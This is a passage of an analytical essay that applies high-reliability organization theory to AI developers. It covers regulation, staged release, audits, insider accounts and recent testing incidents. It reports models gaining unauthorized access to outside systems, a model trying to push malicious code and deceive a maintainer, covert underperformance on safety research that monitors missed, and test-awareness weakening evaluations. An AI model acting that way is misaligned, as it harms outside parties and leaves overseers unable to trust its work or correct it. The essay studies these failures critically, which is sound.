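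The penalties under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. The law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is one two-millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing. Most violations involve failing to publish or report something, making a false statement, or departing from the company's own safety framework. A developer that follows a weak framework and has an accident may therefore not have broken this law.

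The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. A voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering near misses, because its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

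General law can penalize AI developers where AI law does not. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. Three days after the suit, the governor recommended state-set standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. California has already passed two laws on audits, but neither requires any developer to undergo one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

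AI developers therefore face growing outside pressure. It is weaker than the pressure on the organizations the Berkeley group studied, because the developers' overseers know mainly what the developers tell them. By contrast, when an air traffic controller lets two aircraft come too close, the crews of both aircraft can see the mistake.

### Complexity and coupling in training, release and use

An AI model passes through stages that belong at different points on Perrow's chart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that applying his theory to a particular AI deployment requires describing the interactions involved.

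Training is complex but, in most respects, loosely coupled. The data, the training goals and the order of training steps affect one another in ways that engineers often discover only by testing the result. But engineers can pause a run, save copies of the model and return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong, and people outside the company are normally unaffected. This slack disappears if the company connects an unfinished model to the internet or gives it tools during testing. It also shrinks if a model does much of the work of building its successor, because a flaw could pass from one model to the next before anyone notices.

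A developer can choose how tightly coupled a system will be when releasing it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can offer it first to a few hundred users, watch what happens and switch everyone back to the previous version if necessary. In 2024, a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Kroll and colleagues use that case to show that a small component can bring down a much larger system. Sending the update to a small share of machines first would have limited the damage. AI models carry a similar risk, because all customers of a popular model are exposed to the same flaws.

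Staged release works only if someone can halt it. Barkett and colleagues distinguish a version in which the company moves to the next stage unless somebody proves there is a problem, as NASA came to require of objections to launching the shuttle *Challenger*, from one in which the company must produce positive evidence of safety before each stage. In the second version, someone other than the people responsible for shipping has the authority to halt the release.

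A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, gives up rollback. It can release a better version but can't recall the old one, which anyone can copy, run on their own machines and retrain to remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Publication removes one danger, because no single faulty update or shutdown can affect every user at once. It also lets outsiders study the model, which may slowly reduce the first of Perrow's problems, poor understanding.

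Agents, meaning models that take actions through other software, can be both complex and tightly coupled. When a developer's agent works inside a bank's systems, the developer doesn't know those systems in detail and the bank doesn't know the model, so neither can foresee all the ways the two might interact. If several agents work together, an error or malicious instruction accepted by one can spread to the others, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "propagation and contagion". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that very similar agents can spread bad patterns faster. Having one copy of a model check another therefore provides less redundancy than it seems to, just as a second copy of the Mars lander's software would not have saved the spacecraft.

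How tightly an agent is coupled to the rest of the business depends on what the customer allows it to do. An agent that drafts code for a person to review is loosely coupled, while one that can change live systems or send payments is tightly coupled. The customer can loosen the coupling with spending limits, delays and human approval for irreversible actions, but each of these safeguards reduces some of the speed that the customer is paying for.

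Perrow's dilemma about control applies here too, because only the developer can correct a fault in the model everywhere, but only customers know what would happen if the model stopped. Unlike halting flights on a carrier, shutting down a model that many hospitals and banks rely on might not be safe, so an emergency shutdown order would need to account for that risk. Customers can make such an order safer by keeping a way to work without the model.

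### Arguments over borrowing the practices

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made an early case for applying the Berkeley findings to AI. He argued that people and AI systems in high-risk settings must together form a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become one. He gave the example of face recognition, which police used at 15 public events in South Wales. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also received 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all alarms. Officers at an event could check each alarm by hand, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not do so while facing someone believed to be armed.

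Dietterich wrote mainly about organizations that use AI. His rule is harder for developers to follow because they sell the same model to thousands of customers and cannot inspect most of them. They would have to either restrict what the model can do for unknown customers or refuse many sales.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside list organizational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophe and recommend that developers adopt a stronger safety culture, internal audits, staged release and positive demonstrations of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses high-reliability organizations to argue for public audits and stricter standards of evidence in research.

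The main objection to applying high-reliability practices to AI development is that the crews studied by the Berkeley researchers got fast, clear feedback. People usually noticed a mistake on a flight deck within minutes, but a mistake in training a model may stay hidden for months. Checklists help only when people know what to put on them. Deference to expertise is also harder to apply, because the person who knows most about making a model capable may not be the best judge of its dangers. An expensive practice that doesn't fit the work can do harm if staff treat it as a formality and learn to ignore the problems it was meant to catch.

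Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are already at risk of this. They apply the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as routine because nothing terrible has followed. They identify four causes and find all of them in AI development: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and the weakening of independent oversight. They compare companies that test their own models under their own rules with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX.

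Their point about past success is the strongest. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the 24 safe flights before it ruled out only accident rates above about one in eight. Developers have made few major releases, and each new model is more capable than those before it, so they can infer even less about the next one from a clean record.

The rest of their case is weaker. They chose three disasters and looked for shared causes, a habit Perrow criticized in accident investigators. They concede that "consistency is not proof" that developers are drifting, and that AI companies talk about these risks more than NASA or Boeing did. But they propose a test that others could carry out by comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies. The policies should change after new safety information if the companies are learning,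 and loosen after rivals' releases if they are drifting.

Kroll and colleagues support many high-reliability practices but warn against treating a safety culture as something a company can install. They cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. Permission to object matters little if managers can reopen the argument each time. They recommend that the organization decide beforehand which objections will stop the work, and accept the loss when one does. This standard is demanding, but outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a culture. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of catastrophic risk "from AI" itself, which puts them at odds with Hendrycks and his coauthors, but their advice about objections doesn't depend on that dispute.

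In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj calls AI companies "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and one accident could discredit them all. He argues that the nuclear industry faced a similar problem and managed to regulate itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect member companies' plants.

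The comparison with nuclear utilities is encouraging but incomplete. Most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods with each other, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored criticism. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods closely. Steinbock (2026) writes in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the voluntary safety accord several technology companies joined at the White House in September 2026 includes external auditing but lacks effective enforcement.

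### Whether an organization can become highly reliable on purpose

The Berkeley group studied organizations that were already reliable, whereas hospitals have since deliberately tried to become reliable. Stephen Muething and colleagues reported one of the better-documented attempts, at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, in *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (2012). The hospital aimed to cut serious safety events, meaning serious harm to patients that followed a departure from proper care, by 80 percent within four years. It introduced error-prevention measures, reorganized safety management, changed how it investigated causes, publicized the lessons and added measures specific to high-risk areas.

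The rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 events per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, and the average gap between events grew from about 19 days to 55. This was a large improvement, though it missed the target. Staff ratings of safety culture fell in the first year before they improved.

The study compared one hospital with its own past and had no control group, so it cannot separate the program's effect from that of other changes in medicine over the same years, or show which of the five measures helped. The count also depends on what staff report and how the hospital classifies it. Genesis Health System, in Iowa, recorded a fall in serious events to zero over nine years, but its own risk specialists decided which reports needed investigation, and physicians mostly relied on nurses to file reports. Encouraging people to report would raise such counts, and a wish to show progress could lower them.

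Even so, the Cincinnati result is reasonable evidence that an ordinary organization can deliberately become considerably safer over several years, with sustained attention from its leaders. But the hospital had two advantages that AI developers lack. Serious harm was common enough that managers could see within a few years whether the program was working, and medicine had established standards of care for judging mistakes.

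The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is a closer parallel for preventing a rare disaster. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, to ensure that hulls stay watertight and flooding boats can surface. Kroll and colleagues note that the Navy has lost only one submarine since, the *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. SUBSAFE has a narrow goal that inspectors can check part by part. An AI developer could set a similarly narrow goal, such as keeping a model under test from reaching any outside computer, without first solving the harder problem of understanding the model.

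## What incidents, disclosures and insiders show about AI developers

Anthropic has missed that goal at least four times. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

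How Anthropic found these incidents is at least as informative as the incidents themselves. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

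To its credit, Anthropic publicly corrected its own count. But one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, until the company found it while preparing for an outside review.

### Companies' accounts of their own failures

The fullest public account of a bad release decision is probably OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

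OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

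The incident involved the kind of interaction Perrow described, but it was not a normal accident in his sense. The system was loosely coupled, since OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day, and staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time.

The decision to release is more revealing than the technical fault. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call."

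OpenAI's testers had the same kind of trained instinct as the experienced listeners on the carriers, but they had no authority to stop a release. The company promised to change this by treating bad behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the measurements looked good. It also promised tests for flattery and an early trial for volunteers.

The same account shows how much OpenAI relied on learning from failures after release. OpenAI said that tests could not catch everything, that real-world use helped it spot subtler problems, and that it would keep moving quickly to fix them. Failure-tolerant organizations learn this way, which is reasonable for discovering that a chatbot has an irritating tone but less so when the users include people seeking help in a mental health crisis.

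OpenAI published a second account of this kind in November 2026, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed one of its models doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and its investigation did not find the exact cause. As with GPT-4o, people working closely with the model saw something that the automated checks did not, but this time the company followed up.

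Publishing such accounts lets other developers look for the same fault in their own models, and lets outsiders check whether the developer keeps the promises it makes in them. It is not one of the practices the Berkeley group described, since the reporting the group admired was to colleagues who could act on an error.

A company still chooses which failures to write about. Users had already seen the flattery, so OpenAI lost little by admitting it. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that a model was doing poor safety research inside the company, so the November report is better evidence of candor. Neither account helps estimate how often things go wrong. If a developer publishes twice as many reports next year, it may have had more failures or become more honest. The hospitals that counted their own safety events had the same problem.

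### The July 2026 test in Britain

An outside investigator doesn't share the company's motives for choosing what to disclose. The best example so far of an outside investigation is by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. But AISI was also investigating itself, because it had designed and run the test in which an Anthropic model acted against a real software project.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models were given a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organizations. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software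 project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

In 43 runs by AISI, Mythos 5 went out of bounds about one time in five. That rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the filters were off and the runs were not independent. Some later runs used material that an earlier one had left online.

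The incident shows most about AISI as an organization, and the institute was frank about its own part. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to conclude that it could not finish the task within the rules, but it also broke the rules in some runs without this fault. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough. It had not set up real-time monitoring of the runs. The activity began on July 25 and was exposed by a general security alert on July 28, after which staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented a worse outcome.

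AISI has no product to sell and no rival to beat to market, yet it did not revise an old judgment about risk as the models became more capable. Critics attribute this kind of drift at AI companies to commercial pressure, which therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Experts disagreed about how much blame the institute deserved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AISI had used the internet deliberately, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's tests had connected to it by accident and OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organization Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed about the monitoring. This diagnosis is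 encouraging because a developer can watch a test in real time without understanding how the model works.

The incident is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which trained the model but did not design the test. Anthropic's response changed over time. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October it had reviewed the transcripts itself. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," which means the problem was in the model as well as in the test.

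AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers therefore advised testers to take bad behavior seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as unreal.

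Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two reviews disagree about whether training had improved or the newer models were more aware of being tested. A developer that hopes to learn from near misses needs to know which explanation is right. Better training would mean the developer had fixed something, but if the models have become better at recognizing tests, the developer may have lost its warning signal while the fault remains. The newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's awareness of being tested limited what the results could show.

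### What insiders have said

Insiders can describe things that published reports and tests miss, such as how colleagues react to an alarm. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," which the company calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," which grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

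Robinson called his colleagues smart and hardworking, but thought that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Two of Robinson's more specific points appear in a Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He also said that a monitoring system once raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, which someone halted by hand two and a half hours later. AISI took less than an hour to stop its tests after its own alarm.

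Robinson is one witness, and a person who resigns in protest is more likely to be critical than the colleagues who stay. But he oversaw the safety reports for twelve releases, so he was well placed to know how releases worked. His claims are also specific enough for OpenAI to refute if they are wrong, by publishing a timeline of the incident or naming staff with the experience he found missing. In its reply, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant to Robinson's complaint but do not rebut it.

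Robinson's description of trial and error closely matches the Berkeley group's definition of a failure-tolerant organization, and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update supports it. His proposal to follow nuclear plants is less convincing, because their operators know far more about how a reactor works than AI developers know about their models. Robinson seems to have seen this difficulty. According to 华尔街见闻, he also wanted developers to find a way to ensure that models act safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much stronger ones.

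Some employees have raised concerns without leaving. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he was "deeply worried" because models' written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring them. It is a good sign that an employee could say this in public. But Bot Mutiny also cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, but 华尔街见闻 presents both as part of one upheaval at the company. The allegations may be true, but even justified dismissals could make other staff more hesitant to speak up, and the organizations the Berkeley group admired actively encouraged people to report problems.

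### Decisions to stop or continue

A company usually gives something up when it decides to stop, so that decision can be stronger evidence of its priorities than a statement. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model around the start of October 2026, after it failed the company's own safety tests. By November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay was short, but even a few weeks can set a company back against its competitors.

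This shows that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI. It doesn't show whether the company has kept its 2025 promise, because the GPT-4o update had passed its tests and the only sign of a problem was the testers' unease. Any developer faces a harder decision when the measurements look good but an experienced person still objects.

According to 华尔街见闻, a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has final approval over safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined it in September 2026. Such a committee could overrule executives who wanted to release a product. But unlike the sailor on the flight deck, its members are far from the daily work and depend on others to tell them about problems.

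In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

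Withholding the findings was responsible, but it is weak evidence that either company puts safety ahead of output. Neither had to give up a product, and publishing could have helped criminals and embarrassed both companies. Whether to continue the research was a harder choice. According to Digg, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause it, but their joint statement did not announce a pause.

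Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The argument for the change is based on competition, a concern Amodei also raised in his September essay. If rivals carried on, a pause by one developer might set it back a great deal without making the world much safer.

That argument may be right about the effect of a pause, but the commitment also let outsiders know in advance what should make Anthropic stop, so they could have seen whether it did. It was the kind of advance decision that Kroll and colleagues recommend. Without it, outsiders have to trust the company's judgment when the company has the most to lose by stopping. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organized in November cited the change among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

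### Reviews, audits and access to the workplace

Some developers already invite outsiders to check their safety claims, but on terms that limit what the checks can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can have some confidence in this review, but they cannot know whether Anthropic would have vetoed a harsher one. METR expected different terms for its future work.

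In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants verify a company's finances. They argue that testing a finished model is not enough, because danger can also come from poor security, models used only within a company, or the way its leaders make decisions. Auditors would therefore examine training processes and governance records and interview staff.

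The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
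| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The second level would supply much of the missing evidence about AI developers. An auditor with access to release records could find out how often testers objected and what happened next. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which suits companies that release new models every few months.

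They acknowledge two weaknesses in their plan. An audit can turn into a checklist exercise, and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, new ways of paying for audits, and a body to audit the auditors. These measures would help make auditors independent. The checklist problem is harder because auditors need standards to compare a company against, and nobody yet knows which practices make an AI developer safe.

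The Berkeley researchers faced that problem too, and dealt with it by watching people work before deciding what to ask. A recent agreement goes a small way toward this by giving METR access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks to investigate the cybersecurity incidents.

Eight weeks is long enough to reconstruct what went wrong in a few tests and to ask the people involved what they knew. The Berkeley team returned to the carriers over three years and mostly saw days on which nothing went wrong. A comparable study of an AI developer would need observers at routine release meetings, including those where someone raises a doubt and the launch goes ahead anyway. The company would have to let the observers publish what they saw without a veto, and they would need to stay independent of the company while relying on it for access.
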